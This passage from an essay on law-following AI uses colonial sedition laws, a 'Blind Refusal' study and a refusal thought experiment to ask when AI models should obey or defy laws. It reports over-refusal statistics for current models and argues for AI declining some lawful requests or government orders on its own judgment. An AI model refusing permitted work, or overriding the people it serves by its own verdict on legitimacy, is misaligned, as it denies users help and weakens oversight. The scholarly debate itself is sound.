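They say an AI must not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less certain about laws that reflect or deepen inequality, such as a tax that mainly harms a minority too weak to challenge it democratically. Colonial sedition laws fall somewhere between these examples. Their wording usually applied to everyone, but in practice they punished people without a vote for demanding to govern themselves.

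Kolt and colleagues also see the danger in letting an AI choose which laws to follow. People would no longer know which rules applied to them, and the rule of law could weaken. One solution they mention is to make the AI respect international human rights, even where domestic law violates them.

Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose a different limit in *Position*, a short workshop paper. They want AI to respect the rule of law, meaning predictable and uniform rules that bind the state as well as its citizens. An AI should not fabricate evidence, arrange bribes or help anyone evade legitimate courts, but it does not have to obey every statute or carry out every lawful request.

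A standard based on predictability is better at identifying corrupt trials than unjust statutes. It would have helped Jomo Kenyatta, whose trial was unfair, much more than Gandhi, because Judge Broomfield applied a published law predictably in Gandhi's case.

AI companies already publish rules for their models. According to Kolt and colleagues, OpenAI's Model Spec requires its models to comply with applicable laws and ranks conflicting rules in a "chain of command". Anthropic's original 2023 constitution for its Claude models drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The 2026 revision no longer incorporates those texts and is intended to give better guidance on conflicts between values. Kolt and colleagues criticise the companies for choosing these principles with too little public input or scrutiny.

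A requirement to obey "applicable" law does not specify whose law applies. Kolt and colleagues list several possibilities, including the law of the place where the servers are, where the developer or user is, or where the affected people live. In 1958, Egypt recognised Algeria's provisional government, while France prosecuted its supporters. If the server's location determined the applicable law, an Algerian nationalist could have changed how the model treated his rebellion by switching from a provider with servers in Paris to one with servers in Cairo.

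### One pamphlet at three dates

A thought experiment about an imaginary colony can show how much the choice of rule matters. The colony is overseas and belongs to a European state that abstained on Resolution 1514. The colony's sedition ordinance resembles section 124A and remains unchanged from 1952 to 1971. A resident has written a pamphlet calling for independence but not violence, and the government has banned it.

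The colonial administration asks an AI to draft a sedition charge against the pamphlet's author. A colonial subject asks the same AI to help improve and distribute the pamphlet. The table gives the likely results under five possible rules. Its entries are inferences from the legal history, since nobody has run such a test.

| Rule for the AI | 1952 | 1961 | 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey local law | Drafts the charge, refuses the pamphlet | Drafts the charge, refuses the pamphlet | Drafts the charge, refuses the pamphlet |
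| Obey local and international law, with international law prevailing | Drafts the charge, refuses the pamphlet | Doubtful on both | Refuses the charge, may help with the pamphlet |
| Predict the courts | Drafts the charge, refuses the pamphlet | Drafts the charge, refuses the pamphlet | Drafts the charge, refuses the pamphlet |
| Help neither side | Refuses both | Refuses both | Refuses both |
| Judge legitimacy | Depends on its training | Probably refuses the charge and helps with the pamphlet | Refuses the charge and helps with the pamphlet |

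An AI bound to local law would always give the same answer, because the ordinance never changes. It would refuse a charge based on evidence it knew to be false, but it would not refuse this one, because the pamphlet is real and clearly excites disaffection.

International law gave no clear defence in 1952. By 1961 the AI could cite Resolution 1514's call for repression to stop, but it could not be sure that the call was already binding. By 1971 it could be much more confident. A state that has a duty to let a people decide its own future violates that duty by imprisoning those who peacefully ask for the choice, so an AI that drafts the charge helps violate it. The AI's position on the pamphlet was weaker because the right belongs to the people as a whole, and international law had not invalidated the ordinance under which a court could convict an individual.

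An AI that followed its predictions of court rulings would act the same way as one that obeyed local law, because colonial judges applied colonial ordinances. The South African trials of the 1980s suggest that this would have remained true well after 1971, since developments in international law influenced one judge's sentences but did not prevent a conviction. Given an accurate prediction, the author might have expected a shorter sentence, but hardly an acquittal.

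Refusing to help either side can affect them unequally, even though it looks fair, because the effects depend on what other resources each side has. In a colony full of human clerks and prosecutors, the administration would hardly notice the refusal, while a subject without a printing press or a lawyer might have no other help. If AI agents did nearly all the administration's work, the same policy would hinder the government much more.

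Judging legitimacy gives the answers most people would now prefer, but only if the AI judges well. A model trained in 1952 would have learned from the books, newspapers and official reports of the time. Colonial officials and their supporters wrote a large share of these, and many of these writers sincerely believed that the colonies were not ready for independence. The model might have reached the same conclusion and refused on moral grounds to help with the pamphlet. A model trained today would do better on this example mainly because its training data include what happened next.

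The human rights approach does better in 1952 than any rule in the table. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, adopted in 1948, protects freedom of opinion and expression and gives people in non-self-governing territories the same rights as anyone else. An AI that followed it could have refused to draft the charge eight years before Resolution 1514. The declaration was not binding, and it allows limits for public order, which any colonial government would have invoked. But those limits must suit a democratic society, and it is hard to argue that a ban on asking for self-government does.

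With this approach, an AI could also protect the pamphlet without deciding whether its author's nation counted as a people entitled to a state. The General Assembly excluded the Igbo and the Moluccans from the colonial right to independence, but an individual Igbo or Moluccan could still claim the freedom to argue for independence.

### When the law updates, and when it is late

Kolt and colleagues consider it an advantage that the law changes "automatically" as legislatures amend it and courts reinterpret it. Under the second rule in the table, for example, the AI's response to the administration changes from cooperation to refusal between 1952 and 1971 without anyone at the company rewriting its values.

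The pamphlet's author would have gained little from this if a court had convicted him in 1952, because his sentence would probably have ended before the law improved. An authoritative ruling can also come long after the law has changed. An AI asked to prepare the detachment of the Chagos islands in 1965 would have had to rely on General Assembly resolutions or wait 54 years for an answer from the International Court of Justice.

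Independence did not always bring the law up to date either. In 1995, an AI that obeyed Kenyan law would have refused to help Mau Mau veterans organise, because Kenya still banned the movement. In Algeria today, it would have to refuse to help a harki's grandson publish a defence of his grandfather's decision to serve with the French army.

Repressive laws can change much faster than customary law. Customary law on self-determination took years to form, but a law-following AI would have had to accept the emergency regulations in Kenya and the special-powers decrees in Algeria as soon as they took effect. Kolt and colleagues treat frequent legal changes as a technical difficulty for AI systems, but in these cases a slower update would have been safer.

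One partial remedy is to treat irreversible penalties differently from others, as the official in Algiers in 1954 already had reason to do. Developers could design an AI to decline to help with an execution when the legitimacy of the law behind it is seriously disputed. Such a rule might have kept Iveton alive until the amnesty.

### How current models treat unjust rules

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether language models distinguish rules that deserve compliance from rules that do not. They call a rule "defeated" in four situations: the authority behind it is illegitimate, its content is unjust or absurd, someone applies it unfairly, or the user has a justified exception. They also included sound rules as a control and combined these categories with 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords and clubs.

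Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote the 1,290 cases as informal requests for help. Each user asked how to do the forbidden thing, not how to complain about the rule. Automated checks removed cases in which evading the rule gave the model a separate reason to refuse, such as forgery. They also removed cases whose injustice a moderate, impartial observer would not recognise immediately. Two human reviewers each approved 98 percent of a sample of 200.

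The researchers sent the requests to 18 configurations of models from seven families, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. GPT-5.4 then classified the answers without information on which model had produced them. An answer counted as help only if it gave concrete advice that the user could follow. Refusals included both flat refusals and answers that offered sympathy, general information or legal alternatives but left the user unable to do what he had asked.

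Models refused in 75.4 percent of the 19,430 responses about defeated rules and helped in the other 24.6 percent. They helped in 4.2 percent of responses about sound rules, so they distinguished between the two to some extent. They helped most often against illegitimate authorities, but still only 32.9 percent of the time. When the user had a justified exception, they helped 22.7 percent of the time.

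Models may have refused partly because many requests involved information that is dangerous in itself, such as how to get past a security system. The researchers' automated check flagged 57.4 percent of the defeated-rule cases for this reason. In the remaining cases, models still refused 59.6 percent of the time.

The models differed widely. A small version of GPT-5.4 helped with 7.7 percent of requests to evade defeated rules, and no version of GPT-5.4 exceeded 10.8 percent. Turning on the main model's reasoning mode made almost no difference. xAI's Grok-4 helped with 58 percent, but also with 33.5 percent of requests to evade sound rules, so it was more permissive but no better at distinguishing between the two. The researchers thought the Gemini and Claude models did best, but no model often helped users evade defeated rules while rarely helping them evade sound ones.

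According to the GPT-5.4 judge, 57.5 percent of the responses about defeated rules, and 56.5 percent of the refusals, considered whether the rule deserved compliance. The researchers conclude that the models can often recognise a problem with a rule but refuse anyway. This conclusion is less secure than the refusal rate, because human reviewers agreed closely with GPT-5.4 on whether an answer helped but found real consideration of the rule less often than it did.

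It is also unclear how many refusals were blind. GPT-5.4 classified about 70 percent of the answers that did not help as mentioning some harm apart from breaking the rule. The researchers suspect this figure is too high, but some of those models may have had a good reason to refuse. The requests were invented, the models had no instructions from a company or government deploying them, and developers have since released newer models.

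The study included only injustices that a moderate observer would recognise at once. In London or Paris in 1952, many moderate people would have defended a law against sedition in the colonies, so the study's checks might have rejected the pamphlet case. The study also tested only requests from people trying to evade rules, not requests from authorities trying to enforce them. Its results therefore suggest that a current model might refuse to help the colonial subject, but they do not show whether it would draft the sedition charge for the authorities. If it did both, it would strengthen the administration while appearing merely cautious.

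People have long used public forums to share advice on getting around unjust rules, and others could find it there later. Pattison and colleagues are concerned that if people move to private conversations with models that refuse, this public archive will stop growing. An independence movement that depended on such models would have more trouble than Nkrumah's did in learning how to organise an illegal strike.

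### Freezing injustice or backing the wrong rebels

Strict obedience to the law becomes more dangerous as people come to rely on AI for ordinary work. Nkrumah's movement needed people to write articles, run a newspaper and spread instructions for the strikes of 1950. If the movement had relied on AI for this work, and every system had refused to help break the law, Britain might have faced less pressure to hand over power. Kolt and colleagues accept that breaking the law can be morally desirable, as in some acts of civil disobedience, and warn that AI systems that never resisted the law could create new problems.

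But it is also dangerous for an AI to help rebels whenever it thinks their cause is just. The generals who attempted the 1961 coup in Algiers and the white minority government of Southern Rhodesia could have given an AI a persuasive account of their grievances. The test cases in *Blind Refusal* supplied the facts needed to judge the rule, whereas a real user can lie or leave things out. A model may also be too trusting of rebels because its training data contain more about those whom later generations admired.

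A law-following AI would respond well to a military coup. The generals who attempted one in Algeria needed soldiers to carry out illegal orders, and many conscripts helped to defeat them by refusing. An AI designed to reject illegal orders would also have refused, without forming an opinion on Algeria's future.

The generals' case also shows the difference between refusing to repress people and assisting a revolt. If an AI declines to draft a sedition charge, a human prosecutor can still draft it, so a mistaken refusal usually causes only some delay. Helping to plan an armed attack contributes to deaths that nobody can undo, and the AI may be mistaken about the cause, the movement or the likely result. The Dutch conscripts who refused to fight in Indonesia took a much smaller risk with other people's lives than a man who changed sides and fought.

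An AI could refuse to help repress people and still help enforce the law against violence. For example, it could decline to draft a charge over the pamphlet but help prosecute the men who burned families in their huts at Lari. This matches the narrower reading of paragraph 4 of Resolution 1514.

Helping with the pamphlet is assistance, but it is much closer to the refusal than to the attack, because a pamphlet works by persuading readers, who can still disagree or do nothing. The most defensible policy is therefore to refuse to punish peaceful speech, to help people speak, and to give no help with armed revolt. Its serious drawback is that it would have denied help to an Algerian attacking an army post in 1954 after peaceful politics had failed. But it would also have denied help to the OAS, and an AI in 1954 would have had no reliable way to know which armed movements later generations would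 approve of.

The policy also departs from strict law-following, since the pamphlet is illegal. A developer that adopts it must decide which speech laws its models will disregard, which again raises the complaint that a company is imposing its own values. Basing the exception on published human rights standards makes it less arbitrary, but someone must still interpret those standards.

### One model in place of a thousand officials

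These choices are more serious at scale. When people run a government, they disobey one at a time and for different reasons. No single refusal ended the Algerian War, but some saved lives. Teitgen offered to resign, while most of his colleagues stayed. Some French officers ignored orders and brought their harkis to France.

Copies of one AI model are likely to respond similarly to the same order. Suppose a government needs 1,000 officials to carry out an unjust order, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing. On average 50 will refuse, and the chance that nobody does is practically zero. Now suppose 1,000 copies of one model do the work instead, and there is a 5 percent chance that the model's training makes every copy refuse. The average is still 50 refusals, but there is a 95 percent chance that no copy will refuse.

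Real cases are less extreme because officials influence each other, and copies of a model may respond differently if they receive different instructions or information. But the calculation shows why an average refusal rate is not enough to judge the danger. An unjust government that relies on human officials can expect some resistance almost every time, while one that relies on a single model will usually meet none and will occasionally have its whole administration stop.

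A complete stop gives great power to whoever determines the model's behaviour, though it might sound attractive when the order is unjust. A developer could paralyse a government by changing a few lines in the rules it publishes for the model. Courts could gain similar power. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an American district judge whose ruling changes how every law-following AI interprets the law. They suggest giving such disputes to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country. That would reduce the influence of one eccentric judge, but in a colony all the judges might owe their posts to the same government.

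Another suggestion, which O'Keefe and colleagues quote from the forecast *AI 2027*, is that military AI systems could stay out of a genuine constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers. This avoids giving the decision to a developer. It works only if the government still employs enough people who know how to do the work and some of them are willing to refuse.

Using several models from different developers would restore some variety. The range from 7.7 to 58 percent in *Blind Refusal* suggests that they would not all respond alike. But that variety came from how companies trained their models, and Grok-4's greater willingness to help included helping people evade good rules. A government could also test the available models and buy the most obedient one. It would be much harder to screen a thousand officials for obedience before they receive the order.
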